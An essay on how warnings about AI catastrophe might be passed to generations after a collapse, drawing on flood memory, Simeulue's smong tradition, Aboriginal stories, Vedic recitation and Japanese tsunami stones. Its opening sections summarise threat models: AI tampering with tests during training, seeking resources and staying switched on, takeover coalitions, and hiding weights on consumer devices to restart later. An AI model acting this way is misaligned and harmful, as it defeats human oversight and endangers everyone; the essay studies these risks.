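# Passing warnings about AI danger to later generations after a collapse

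## Who would need a warning about AI, and when?

A warning to later generations about artificial intelligence (AI) is a message from people who know the technology, or who lived through a disaster it caused, to people who might build it again. The case for leaving one depends on advanced AI causing a catastrophe, civilization collapsing, some people surviving, and their descendants long afterwards regaining the science and industry to make advanced AI again. Collapse here means that most of the world loses the industry, states and trade that advanced technology needs. Rebuilding means recovering to the point where somebody could make advanced AI again. Rerun risk is the chance that the second attempt to build advanced AI ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

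### What people fear from advanced AI

Modern AI systems learn from examples. Engineers feed text, images and other data into a large mathematical structure, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The resulting numbers, called model weights, make up the finished model, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. For the purposes of a warning, advanced AI is general-purpose AI so capable that losing control of it could endanger a whole civilization.

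Nobody writes a trained AI system's behaviour line by line, so its makers cannot simply look up what goals it will pursue. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can start small, as when a system rewarded in training whenever its code passes a test learns to tamper with the test. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that such danger requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Extra resources, freedom of action and staying switched on can all help a system finish its task, and that alone could set it against people. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable AI must behave this way. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control.

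According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe. People might turn very powerful AI into a weapon, for instance by using it to develop a pathogen, or lose control of it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term loss of control for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

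AI insiders share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected figures including 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who described such numbers as wild guesses, and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. More accurate estimates would still be little help in planning a warning. A message to descendants makes sense only for some kinds of collapse, but some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others include collapse or the loss of human control over society.

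### Catastrophes with survivors

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, with no say over the future. A warning would help nobody in any of these cases. It would be useful only after a catastrophe that caused industrial civilization to collapse but left recovery possible.

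An AI takeover that fails is the clearest route to such an outcome. Suppose a coalition of AI systems tries to seize control and people stop it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems that stayed on their side. The fight could involve nuclear exchanges, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and the loss of most of the electrical grid. The takeover would fail, but the society that depended on the same grid would collapse too.

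Much of the damage from an AI catastrophe could come from the defence against it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists what an AI system operating at global scale depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. In the most serious class of incident, governments would deliberately shut down power and production, disrupting food, water and medical care, probably for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve this step for when humanity is about to be completely disempowered, and mentions nuclear weapons or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse as possible ways to force the shutdown.

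Even a deliberate attempt at extermination might leave people alive. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team judged the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter from the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely fall short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would spare more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He does not rule out extinction, since a combination of pathogens or a few hundred megatons of very strong greenhouse gases might cause it. But the AI would also have to keep running without human support after society started to collapse. An AI that struck before it could run its own power stations and chip factories would destroy what it depended on, which could also leave survivors free of its control.

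Other writers expect the AI to win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that people lose control of superhuman AI by default. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) makes the argument most relevant to a warning. It says that people left free could try to build a competing superintelligence, and that getting rid of them looks much easier for the AI in charge than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) makes a related objection to Vermeer's argument. It says that people who lose control will probably never regain it, so an AI that failed to kill everyone at first would have as much time as it needed.

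Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less pessimistic about deaths, with a guess of about 25 percent for extinction after a successful takeover and an expected death toll of roughly half the people now living. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources a dominant AI will eventually command, so even a very slight preference for doing so might be enough. The survivors would still hold no power, because takeover in this analysis means that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all of it. Redwood Research also notes that failed takeover attempts along the way might kill many people.

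The argument over how many people would die is therefore less relevant here than it seems. Billions of people could survive a takeover and never get the chance to build another AI, while a few hundred thousand survivors of a failed takeover might have descendants who could. A warning would be useful only if the AI lost or destroyed the industry it runs on, and neither the p(doom) figures nor Redwood Research's estimates isolate that case. It covers a fairly narrow range of outcomes, worse than an incident that governments contain but short of a lasting takeover.

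Civilization could also collapse for reasons unconnected with AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, before anyone had built a dangerous system. Survivors would then have no AI disaster to remember and would know of the danger only from old forecasts. The pseudonymous A_donor wrote *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* (2022) with such a collapse in mind.

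### The long wait

A ban on training neural networks forbids nothing that people without electricity could do. They cannot break it, test it or profit from it, but somebody would have to keep copying, teaching or guarding it for the benefit of engineers, investors and officials in a much later society. Those people will need the warning at about the time when chips and data become plentiful enough for somebody to try training a network. The work of preserving the warning is wasted if it is lost a generation before then, and a warning that turns up only after companies and armies have put money into the project may come too late to change much.

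One early use for a warning would be to tell the first survivors what to leave switched off. Gruetzemacher describes how a hostile AI could hide pieces of its weights on ordinary consumer devices, along with a program that restarts it once people begin to relax the emergency measures. If survivors restored the networks before removing the threat, they would face the same danger again. But they would have witnessed the events themselves, so they wouldn't need a message from the past, and this danger should shrink as the old machines decay.

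A_donor thought that a severe catastrophe might delay the development of more capable AI by many decades, centuries or longer. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) offers a seemingly more definite picture. It simulates ten imagined futures for civilization in yearly steps over 1,000 years. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year while a stock of resources runs down. Collapse comes when the stock reaches zero, or when a random yearly draw produces an external disaster, one example of which is misaligned AI. Collapse cuts technology to a set fraction of its previous level. Nothing changes for a set number of years, called the recovery delay, and then part of the resource stock returns and growth resumes.

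In the seven futures that collapse in every run, the recovery delay is 40 to 100 years. An eighth, which usually escapes collapse, has a delay of 20 years, and the remaining two never collapse and have no delay. Blanco and colleagues set these delays as inputs to the model, choosing them to suit the story behind each future. They assumed, for instance, that a centralized government can reorganize faster than a fragmented one. They state that the values are "not based on empirical observation", so the 40 to 100 years are not a finding about how long real recoveries take.

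The delay also covers only the period without growth. Suppose "Wild West", a future with a fragmented and competitive society, collapses at its starting level of technology, which the model sets at 1. Technology falls to 0.3, stays there for 70 years, and then grows by 0.0026 a year. Regaining the lost 0.7 takes another 0.7 / 0.0026 ≈ 270 years, so the full recovery takes about 340 years. The same calculation for the other six futures that collapse gives totals from roughly 180 to 525 years. These totals assume that no further collapse interrupts the recovery. In Wild West, only a tenth of the resource stock comes back after a collapse, and at the model's rate of use it would last about 47 years before the next collapse.

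On the model's assumptions, the standstill alone could outlast nearly everyone who remembered the disaster, with centuries of regrowth still to come. The model can't be used to estimate when somebody could build AI again, because it has no threshold for AI, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a recovered civilization need not reproduce today's technologies at all. Whoever designed the warning would therefore have to plan for several lifetimes, possibly many, without knowing when people would be able to build AI again.

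### Four things a warning could pass on

Warning later generations about AI could mean telling them that the disaster happened, why it happened, what to avoid, or how AI was built. These four messages differ considerably in how hard they are to pass on and how much harm they could do.

The easiest part of a warning to pass on is that the disaster happened. The story that people once made thinking machines, and that the machines or the fight against them ended the old world, needs no technical vocabulary. But it gives a future engineer almost nothing to work with, and a sceptical one could take it for a myth.

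Explaining why the collapse happened is much harder, partly because the survivors may not know. A dead power grid looks the same whether a misaligned AI attacked it, a hostile group attacked it with an obedient AI, or a government cut the power to keep an AI from spreading. Gruetzemacher also allows for accidents without an adversary, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to step in. A mistake about the cause would lead to the wrong remedy. If the AI was misaligned but descendants believed that wicked owners had misused it, they might see no harm in building another one for better owners, which would repeat the error.

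Warnings about what to avoid take the form of rules. People can follow a rule for centuries without understanding the reason for it, which gives rules an advantage over explanations. But rules are based on the technology their writers knew, so a ban on training very large models of the present kind might not cover someone who reached advanced AI by another method. Much of alignment research belongs either with these rules or with the account of what caused the disaster, because it records which safeguards failed and what went wrong inside the systems.

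Construction knowledge is knowledge of how AI was built. It includes the algorithms, training methods, data and chip manufacture, and, as an extreme case, the model weights. A warning may need to include some of it, since a reader who has never heard of training cannot learn what goes wrong in training. But it could also help people rebuild AI sooner, which makes it an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

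The date of writing also limits the choice. People alive before any such catastrophe can explain training and misalignment in detail, but they can only predict the disaster. Survivors could describe what happened, but they might have no specialists left to explain it. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a proposal to send a similar message to other civilizations, acknowledges that senders who write early would also lose credibility if aligned AI arrives after all.

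Very little other writing deals directly with AI warnings. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists more than a hundred posts, many of them about food supply, nuclear war, past collapses and the odds of recovery. Two titles concern facing AI after a collapse. A_donor's post is mostly a plan for archives and for refuges where researchers could keep working, and the other is *Rerunning the Time of Perils* (December 2025) by the philosopher William MacAskill. Blanco and colleagues describe communication between generations as a "vastly unexplored" way to speed recovery, and the studies they cite are mainly about toxic and nuclear waste. They divide the methods into indirect ones, such as education, which pass a message from each generation to the next, and direct ones, such as an altered landscape or an artifact, which a stranger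 who finds them must be able to understand.

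## How long do communities remember a disaster?

Floods that return only once in several lifetimes show whether a community still acts on a warning after everyone who saw the danger has died. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (2019), Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka studied seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, and compared where people founded towns and villages before and after each one. If people remembered a flood, the settlements they founded after it should be higher up than earlier ones.

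### Villages that went back to the river

Fanta and colleagues measured how high 1,293 settlements from nine centuries stood above the normal level of the nearest river or stream. They counted 25 years as a generation and compared settlements from the generation before a flood with those from the generations after it. The Vltava's catchment was the test area, and the rest of what is now the Czech Republic was the control.

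In the first generation after a flood, people built new settlements higher up. The second generation built at about the old height again, and the third and fourth showed no further trend. Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses. They call it a myth that communities pass down knowledge of events in the distant past and act on it.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The control region, outside the Vltava catchment, should show what happens without the flood, but the height of settlements rose more there than inside the catchment, from a lower starting point. Fanta and colleagues answer that many of these floods struck other Czech rivers too. That is plausible, but it leaves no unflooded region for comparison. Something else could have led people to build higher across the whole country, although it would have had to coincide with several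 of the floods.

As a second measure, Fanta and colleagues checked whether each of the 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones stood inside the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. The share that did, however, was not significantly different before and after floods. From the 17th to the 19th century, people built roughly 10 to 15 percent of new settlements in flood zones even after major floods. Builders may have known to build higher but not how high, since nobody kept systematic records of where the water had stopped.

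There is also some evidence that communities learned over longer periods. Near the Vltava, settlements from the period after a flood stood on higher ground in later centuries than in earlier ones. Each generation may have passed something on, or later settlers may have been moving into hillier country.

The villagers may also have remembered the floods and still chosen to live near the water. They needed it every day, whereas a great flood came once in several generations. *Modeling the Impacts of Urban Flood Risk Management on Social Inequality* expresses this trade-off as an equation in which awareness of floods pushes a settlement away from the river and the economic benefits of the riverbank pull it back. If so, the locations of the Czech settlements reflect how much weight people gave to the danger, which can shrink even while they remember it. A later society could likewise know the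 whole story of an AI disaster and decide that the benefits of AI were worth the risk.

### After the last witness

The German scholar Jan Assmann distinguished two kinds of shared memory. As *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026) summarizes his theory, people pass on communicative memory through everyday conversation, especially within families, and it lasts three to four generations, or about 80 to 100 years. Cultural memory is preserved in texts, monuments, rituals and schooling. It can outlast every witness, but only if people keep using and reinterpreting it.

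A medieval chronicle suggests how far back communicative memory reaches. Fritsche Closener of Strasbourg wrote that when the Rhine flooded in 1343, nobody alive had seen or heard of the river rising so high. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* takes this to mean that no such flood had happened for at least three generations, or about 100 years. Closener's remark does not rule out a bigger flood before that, because people alive in 1343 would not have heard of it.

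People in the Czech settlements stopped being extra cautious well before communicative memory should have run out. Between 25 and 50 years after a flood, some witnesses were still alive and many more people had heard their stories. So people can stop acting on a warning decades before they forget it. Fanta and colleagues argue that written chronicles of the floods had no effect on how ordinary people behaved, though they did not test who had read or heard them.

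### What changes in the retelling

A story also changes as people pass it on. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) measured this in 15 chains of up to ten people, using triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan and then discussed it with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed the conversations and identified 61 separate pieces of information in them.

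In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People in the chain also added seven pieces, two of which were among the five left at the end. Across the 15 chains, losses were heaviest at the start, after which each piece had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step.

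The chains' messages also became less alike, although Moussaïd and colleagues had given every chain the same articles. On average, 53 percent of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first step, and 87 percent was missing by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests. Survivors of the same AI disaster who settled in different valleys could also end up with accounts that hardly overlap.

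People passed on alarm more reliably than information. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves showing that about 24 percent of negative statements about triclosan remained at the tenth step, compared with 11 percent of positive ones. People who worried more about chemicals tended to drop the reassuring parts, and listeners shifted their own opinions slightly less than halfway towards the tone of what they heard.

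In computer simulations of people passing a message along a long chain, the way the message changed depended on what they already believed. A balanced message became alarming among worried people and reassuring among unworried ones. A message could even end up supporting the opposite of what it first said. A society that feared thinking machines might therefore keep the fear and lose the reasons for it, while one that had begun to want such machines might turn the same warning into encouragement.

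Hardship would not necessarily increase alarm. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, repeated the triclosan task with 146 people and found that stress beforehand weakened the amplification.

These experiments probably overestimate how fast a family story would decay. The participants were strangers who heard about an unfamiliar chemical only once, whereas a grandmother can repeat a story for years and correct a child who gets it wrong.

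### A formula for forgetting

Flood researchers describe a community's memory of a flood as fading quickly at first and then more slowly over the years. Information passed on through conversations follows the same curve if each piece has a constant 20 percent chance of being lost each time. *Sociohydrology*, a review of research on how people and water systems affect each other, credits Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues with using fading memory to explain why long periods without floods can leave people more exposed. The group's early papers include *Socio-hydrology* (2013).

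In the simplest version, memory M jumps when a flood strikes and then loses the same fraction of itself every year:

dM/dt = −μM, which gives M(t) = M₀e^(−μt)

Here M₀ is the level just after the flood, t is the number of years since, and μ is the rate of forgetting. The half-life, the time it takes for memory to halve, is 0.693/μ.

If the memory of a disaster has a half-life of 25 years, or one generation in the Czech study, half of it is left after 25 years, a quarter after 50 and about 6 percent after 100. After 200 years, or eight half-lives, (1/2)⁸ = 1/256 is left, or about 0.4 percent. The "Wild West" future in Blanco and colleagues' simulations takes 340 years to recover fully, and by then about 0.008 percent is left.

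The 25-year figure is in line with what modellers use. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) sets the decay rate at 0.028, which gives a half-life of about 25 years if the rate is per year. *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* fits a similar model to floods in Dresden and estimates half-lives of 17 years for awareness of the risk and 34.5 years for preparedness. Earlier literature put the half-life of awareness at 7 to 10 years. In the model, awareness and preparedness had both fallen almost to zero by 2002, when Dresden had its first flood in more than 50 years.

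M is an index, though, and nobody could measure 0.4 percent of a memory. The constant rate is also an assumption. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) finds that memory of events including earthquakes and the deaths of notable people falls exponentially at first, as in the flood models, but then follows a power law, a curve that flattens out much more. By year 200, the constant rate would leave 1/128 of the memory present in year 25, whereas a power law with the typical exponent of about 0.3 would leave more than half. It is uncertain whether the slow phase continues for centuries.

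One reason for the slowdown could be that communicative and cultural memory fade at different speeds. *Improving Representation of Collective Memory in Socio-hydrological Models* surveyed 683 people on a Chinese floodplain, and a model with separate spoken and recorded channels fitted their answers better. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) applies the same idea to the attention that inventors and physicists give to earlier work. If u is communicative memory and v is cultural memory, the model amounts to:

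du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Communicative memory fades at rate p and becomes cultural memory at rate r. Cultural memory fades at rate q.

Suppose, for illustration, that communicative memory still has a half-life of 25 years, but a tenth of what leaves it enters cultural memory, which has a half-life of 200 years. After 200 years, about 6 percent of the original memory remains, some 15 times as much as without that transfer, and nearly all of it is cultural. Under these assumptions, anyone planning for a long gap should care more about getting the story into songs, schools or ceremonies than about making the first witnesses remember it vividly. A few traditions that have lasted much longer than the flood models would predict show what this can involve.

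### The smong stories of Simeulue

On Simeulue, an Indonesian island off Sumatra, the word for a tsunami is *smong*. The word also stands for a story and for the rule that people should run to the hills at once if the sea draws back after a strong earthquake. The story comes from a tsunami in 1907. Accounts of the death toll vary widely. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* reports that 50 to 70 percent of the islanders died, Seasia's *Simeulue* (2026) cites the Aceh Tsunami Museum's figure of more than 1,800 deaths, and The World's *Some people on Indonesia's Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024) reports hundreds of deaths.

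On 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck close to Simeulue. *How an Oral History Saved Thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that waves of more than 10 metres reached the village of Langi within ten minutes of the shaking. An official warning could have done little in that time. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* attributes seven deaths among Simeulue's roughly 83,000 people to the tsunami. A government count a year later listed 44 dead and one missing on the island, but this may include victims of another earthquake in March 2005. The same count listed 129,775 dead and 38,786 missing across Aceh Province.

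Parents and grandparents taught children the rule early. One islander remembered his grandmother repeating it as she rocked the children to sleep in a cloth swing, and others learned it through songs and family stories. People also knew which hill to run to and which slopes to avoid because of landslides. They remembered the history behind the rule less exactly. According to the Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives*, the islanders had merged two earthquakes into one, but the mistake did no harm because the instruction was still right.

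The rule worked poorly for people who had not grown up with it. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* describes a man, YN, who had moved there from the nearby island of Nias and heard about smong only from neighbours. When the others ran to the hills in 2004, he walked to the shore to see whether the story was true. He saw a large dark wave and survived by climbing a coconut tree. The 1907 tsunami had hit Nias too, yet he had not brought a similar story with him, though one man's experience is weak evidence about a whole island.

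Another islander, Almahdi, was away from home in 2004 and shouted "Smong! Run!" at the people around him. They did not know the word and looked at him as if he were mad, PreventionWeb reports, and many of them died within the hour.

Smong is strong evidence that a spoken warning can save lives, but weaker evidence that one can last for centuries. The tsunamis of 1907 and 2004 were only 97 years apart, which is within the usual range of communicative memory. Some of the older islanders had heard the story from grandparents who survived the first one. Frequent earthquakes also gave families regular occasions to repeat the warning. And Simeulue is famous because its story worked, while places where a similar story died out attract much less attention.

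The tradition is already changing. Younger islanders also hear it from their families, but some believe it only after seeing videos of the 2004 tsunami. Local officials now aim their teaching at people born since then. The islanders have also begun to record the memory in physical form. They have a monument, and somebody added the date 1907 to the victims' graves, though only around the 1990s. Japanese villages had carved tsunami warnings on stones long before.

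### Aboriginal stories of a rising sea

The most ambitious claim about how long spoken memory can last comes from Australia. As the ice sheets of the last ice age melted, the sea covered wide stretches of the coast, reaching roughly its present level about 7,000 years ago. Nunn and Reid (2016), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places about land that is now under water. They argue that most of these stories began with people who saw the sea rise.

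In one set of stories, a man called Ngurunduri chases his two runaway wives as they cross on foot from the mainland of South Australia to Kangaroo Island, then makes the sea rise and drown them. Nunn and Reid used charts of the sea floor to work out that people could have walked across when the sea was 32 to 35 metres lower than today. According to a published reconstruction of past sea levels, the sea was last that low between about 10,080 and 10,950 years ago. Most of the other places gave ages of 7,000 to 13,000 years, while two could be recent.

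This method dates the landscape in the story but can't show that the story is as old, because someone might have seen a shallow channel much later and imagined people walking across it. Nunn and Reid acknowledge this problem. Some Aboriginal traditions describe the formation of meteorite craters that are older than any human presence in Australia, so the tellers must have worked out or invented the event afterwards. Nunn and Reid think this is less likely for stories about drowned land, because an ordinary coastline gives little sign that it used to lie further out.

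The historian David Henige had already attacked claims of this kind in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe* (2009). Missionaries in Australia often began their teaching with Genesis, so a flood story written down in the 19th century might come partly from the story of Noah. The sea around Australia has also been nearly stable for 4,000 to 6,000 years, so nothing happened to refresh the memory. Henige points out that small family lines often die out within a few generations, and that epidemics and wars have often cut off teaching from one generation to the next. He also doubts accounts of societies that punished inaccurate storytellers, because without the original version nobody could tell that a storyteller had changed it.

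Nunn and Reid draw a good distinction between the Australian stories, in which the land stays under water, and the story of Noah, in which the flood recedes. They also stress that the Australian stories come from almost every part of the coast, fit the local geography and share one theme. The shared theme is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were looking for stories about drowned land. However, they add that they know of no Aboriginal stories in which the sea falls and exposes new land.

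To explain how accounts could last so long, Nunn and Reid describe how Aboriginal people check them today. A man teaches his children the stories of his country, and his daughter's children are responsible for checking that his son has learned them properly. Scientific American's *Ancient Sea Rise Tale Told Accurately for 10,000 Years* calls this "cross-generational scaffolding". People also had a practical reason to keep telling the stories. On the Queensland coast, the Indindji people continued to speak of Mudaga, an island that had vanished under the sea, and Nunn and Reid suggest that knowing about it helped to prove a family's connection to its land. They admit that nobody can be sure such customs existed thousands of years ago.

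A story that lasts 7,000 years must pass through about 280 generations of 25 years each. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing it on, the chance of it surviving down a single line of tellers would be 0.99²⁸⁰, or about 6 percent. Over 200 years, or eight generations, the chance would be about 92 percent, and it would still be 43 percent if each generation had only a 90 percent chance of passing the story on. The odds would be better if many families told the same story, since one could relearn it from another.

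An AI warning could survive until a society recovers even if Nunn and Reid are wrong. They challenge the view that spoken memories of particular events generally last no more than 500 to 800 years. Even that limit is longer than most of the recoveries in Blanco and colleagues' simulations, which took roughly 180 to 525 years, though few stories can be expected to last that long.

The stories may preserve an event but change its cause, which should worry anyone who wants to pass on an explanation. In a story from MacDonnell Bay in South Australia, a landowner catches a woman stealing wattle gum and calls on the sea to drown her. If this is a real memory, the tellers remembered that good land had disappeared but came to explain the loss as a punishment for theft. In the same way, later generations could remember that machines destroyed the cities but believe they did so because somebody had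 insulted them.

### Vedic recitation

Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest sacred texts of Hinduism, aim to preserve every syllable. Scholars usually date the hymns of the Rigveda, the earliest Veda, to the second millennium BCE. Teachers passed them on by mouth for many centuries before anybody wrote them down, and some still teach them this way. Reciters from distant parts of India agree very closely on the wording.

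Advanced students learn the same text in several arrangements. If A, B, C and D are four words in a row, the main patterns look like this:

| Pattern | What the student recites |
|---|---|
| Continuous text | A B C D |
| Word by word (*pada*) | A / B / C / D |
| Steps (*krama*) | AB / BC / CD |
| Braid (*jaṭā*) | AB BA AB / BC CB BC / CD DC CD |
| Dense (*ghana*) | AB BA ABC CBA ABC / BC CB BCD DCB BCD / and so on |

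If a student forgets the word C, the continuous text becomes "A B D", which might still make sense, and a tired teacher might miss the error. In the step pattern, the student says AB, BD while everyone else says AB, BC, CD, so the recitation goes wrong at the second pair and ends one pair early. If the student swaps B and C, the pairs become AC, CB, BD, and all three are wrong.

The longer patterns make a mistake even harder to hide. In the dense pattern, a word from the middle of a verse comes up 13 times: three times in the group that starts two words earlier, five in the next group and five in its own. A student who replaces that word with a similar one in one place will contradict the other twelve. The mistake would go unnoticed only if the student made the same substitution every time, forwards and backwards, and in the other patterns too.

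Reciting words backwards also stops people from guessing. The triclosan participants filled gaps and changed details to suit what they already believed, which is easy to do when a message has an obvious meaning. "C B A" makes no sense, so a student has to remember the sounds. Sanskrit words change sound where they meet, and the word-by-word version records how each one sounds on its own.

Henige asked how anyone could detect an error without the original. Reciters can catch some errors by comparing one pattern with another, and with what other reciters say. But if a whole school adopted the same wrong word in every pattern, only comparison with a school elsewhere could expose it. The patterns also can't reveal errors older than they are.

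Memorizing a text word for word does not preserve its meaning, because a person can recite it perfectly without understanding it. Ancient Indian commentators were already arguing about what some of the words in the Vedic hymns meant. The training also takes years, often starting in childhood, so it needs priesthoods or schools that can support students.

### What an AI warning could copy

Teaching children would be the easiest part to copy. A lullaby about machines that learned too much needs no electricity, and parents could sing it within a few years of a collapse. A community that could spare the time might also memorize a short text by the Vedic method. That could protect the wording from the kind of drift seen in the triclosan experiment, but somebody would still have to explain what the words meant.

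A rule about AI, such as "Never build a machine that learns by itself", could be about as short as the smong rule, but it would be much harder to obey. If people on Simeulue run uphill and no wave comes, they have lost an hour or so. People who obeyed the AI rule would give up a useful technology indefinitely, without being able to tell whether they had been right. They would be more like the Czech villagers, because they would want the technology every day, as the villagers wanted the water, and might never see the disaster they had been warned about.

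An AI warning has no close equivalent to the natural cue. An earthquake shakes everyone on Simeulue at once, and the sea then visibly draws back. After a collapse, people might go for centuries without seeing anything that reminded them of AI. Signs of its return would appear gradually, and mostly to engineers. The warning could name one in advance, such as a machine that learns from examples instead of following written instructions, but until such machines returned, that description would mean as little to most listeners as "smong" did to the people around Almahdi.

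The engineers might also do as YN did and check whether the old story was true. A small learning machine would probably do no harm, and its success could make the warning look foolish. To test the part about very powerful AI, they would have to build such an AI.

The ruins of data centres or power stations could make the story of an AI disaster more believable, as the marked graves have done for the tsunami story on Simeulue. But another AI disaster could start anywhere with enough computers, and teaching children to stay away from ruins would not teach them what to avoid building.

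The story of Mudaga suggests a more useful lesson, if Nunn and Reid have understood it correctly. It supported the Indindji's claim to the land, so they had a reason to keep telling it even if they didn't fear the sea. A warning about AI could likewise become part of something people wanted to keep for other reasons, such as a festival or a coming-of-age test. It would then be more likely to survive centuries when nobody had any practical use for it, although the people who kept the festival might come to think of the warning as only a story.

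## Did Japan's tsunami stones save lives?

Villages on the Sanriku coast of north-eastern Japan began to record their tsunamis in stone within months, whereas Simeulue's islanders began only about 90 years after theirs. Tsunamis hit the coast in 1896, 1933 and 1960, and people put up hundreds of stones to mourn the dead, record the damage or tell their descendants where to live. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, which left about 20,000 people dead or missing, provide a test of whether the stones did any good.

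### From mourning to instructions

Metoki (目時, 2026), a curator at the Iwate Prefectural Museum, spent 15 years finding and revisiting the stones in Iwate, which has one of the largest collections of any Japanese prefecture. *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture* counts 231 surviving monuments to tsunamis before 2011. Of these, 91 are memorials to the dead, 105 commemorate the disaster itself, 31 mark how far the water came, and four fit none of these groups.

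The custom is older elsewhere in Japan. Garnier and Lahournat (2022) report in *Japanese stone monuments and disaster memory* that the oldest known tsunami stone dates from 1380 and carries a Buddhist scripture for people who died in 1361. But only about a tenth of the disaster monuments in the national database they used are older than 1850, and Metoki found no tsunami stone in Iwate that was certainly older than 1896. The 2011 tsunami therefore tested messages that were at most 115 years old.

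Most of the early stones in Iwate were for mourning. Communities put them up over several decades, often on Buddhist anniversaries of the deaths. A commemorative stone from 1899 in Yamada lists 72 deaths and the loss of 56 houses and nine cattle and horses, and ends with a plea to stay on guard. The folklorist Yanagita Kunio complained that such texts were in literary Chinese and that nobody stood in front of the stones any more.

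Donations from readers of the Tokyo Asahi Shimbun paid for most of the stones put up after the 1933 tsunami. The newspaper gave leftover donations to the damaged towns and villages, and Iwate Prefecture advised them to place the stones on the line the water had reached. Communities put up at least 66 monuments in 1933 and 1934 alone.

Many of these stones carried instructions. According to the one in Fudai, a tsunami follows a big earthquake, and people should gather on high ground. They should also have a high place ready nearby, because the water will overtake anyone who tries to run far. The stone's last rule forbids building houses below the land the prefecture had approved for housing. A 1940 stone in the village of Tanohata gives similar advice in simple script, with some words spelled as local people pronounced them.

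### The rule at Aneyoshi

The most famous instruction is on a stone in Aneyoshi, a fishing hamlet in the city of Miyako. Tsunamis destroyed the hamlet in 1896, leaving two survivors, and in 1933, leaving four. People then rebuilt higher up and put the stone below their new houses. Its central rule, in Garnier and Lahournat's translation, is "Do not build homes below this point". The rest of the text is a promise of peace for descendants who live on high ground, a record of the two disasters, and a request to stay cautious however much time passes.

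The residents kept the rule for nearly 80 years. In 2011 the tsunami reached 38.9 metres above sea level at Aneyoshi, one of the highest measurements in Iwate, according to survey figures in *Regional Characteristics of Tsunami Height in Iwate Derived from Tsunami Run-up Borderline* by Yanagawa, Sakai and Koshino. The water did not reach the houses. But the rule could protect people only while they were at home. A mother and her three children from Aneyoshi died when the tsunami caught their car on lower ground outside the hamlet.

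Metoki argues that the text on the stone only partly explains why nobody built lower down. The hamlet was small, and its people knew that tsunamis had wiped it out twice. They lived on the hillside but kept using the shore, which had a harbour, fishing huts and later a campsite. In 1982 local people added a statue of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion, and relatives of the dead held a memorial ceremony there every year.

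An inscription near the statue also recorded that the district had recovered from the 1896 tsunami, and people were beginning to forget it, when the next one came. Aneyoshi's residents moved uphill for good only after a tsunami destroyed the village for the second time in 37 years.

### Villages that stayed uphill and villages that did not

Yoshihama, further south, moved uphill after 1896 and escaped the worst of the 1933 tsunami. The geographer Yamaguchi Yaichirō praised it in his 1943 book on tsunamis and villages. In 2011 the water rose only a few centimetres above the floor of the house nearest the sea, and people on low ground got away quickly.

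Yoshihama's residents had turned the old village site into rice fields, which gave them a good reason not to build there. They also had a yearly reminder of why they had moved. Kashiwazaki, the village head who led the work, was away on business when the 1896 tsunami killed his wife, his baby daughter and the relatives who had gathered to discuss his brother's marriage. Every August, his descendants still hang a scroll of the dead beside the family altar, and members of 30 to 40 households come to pray.

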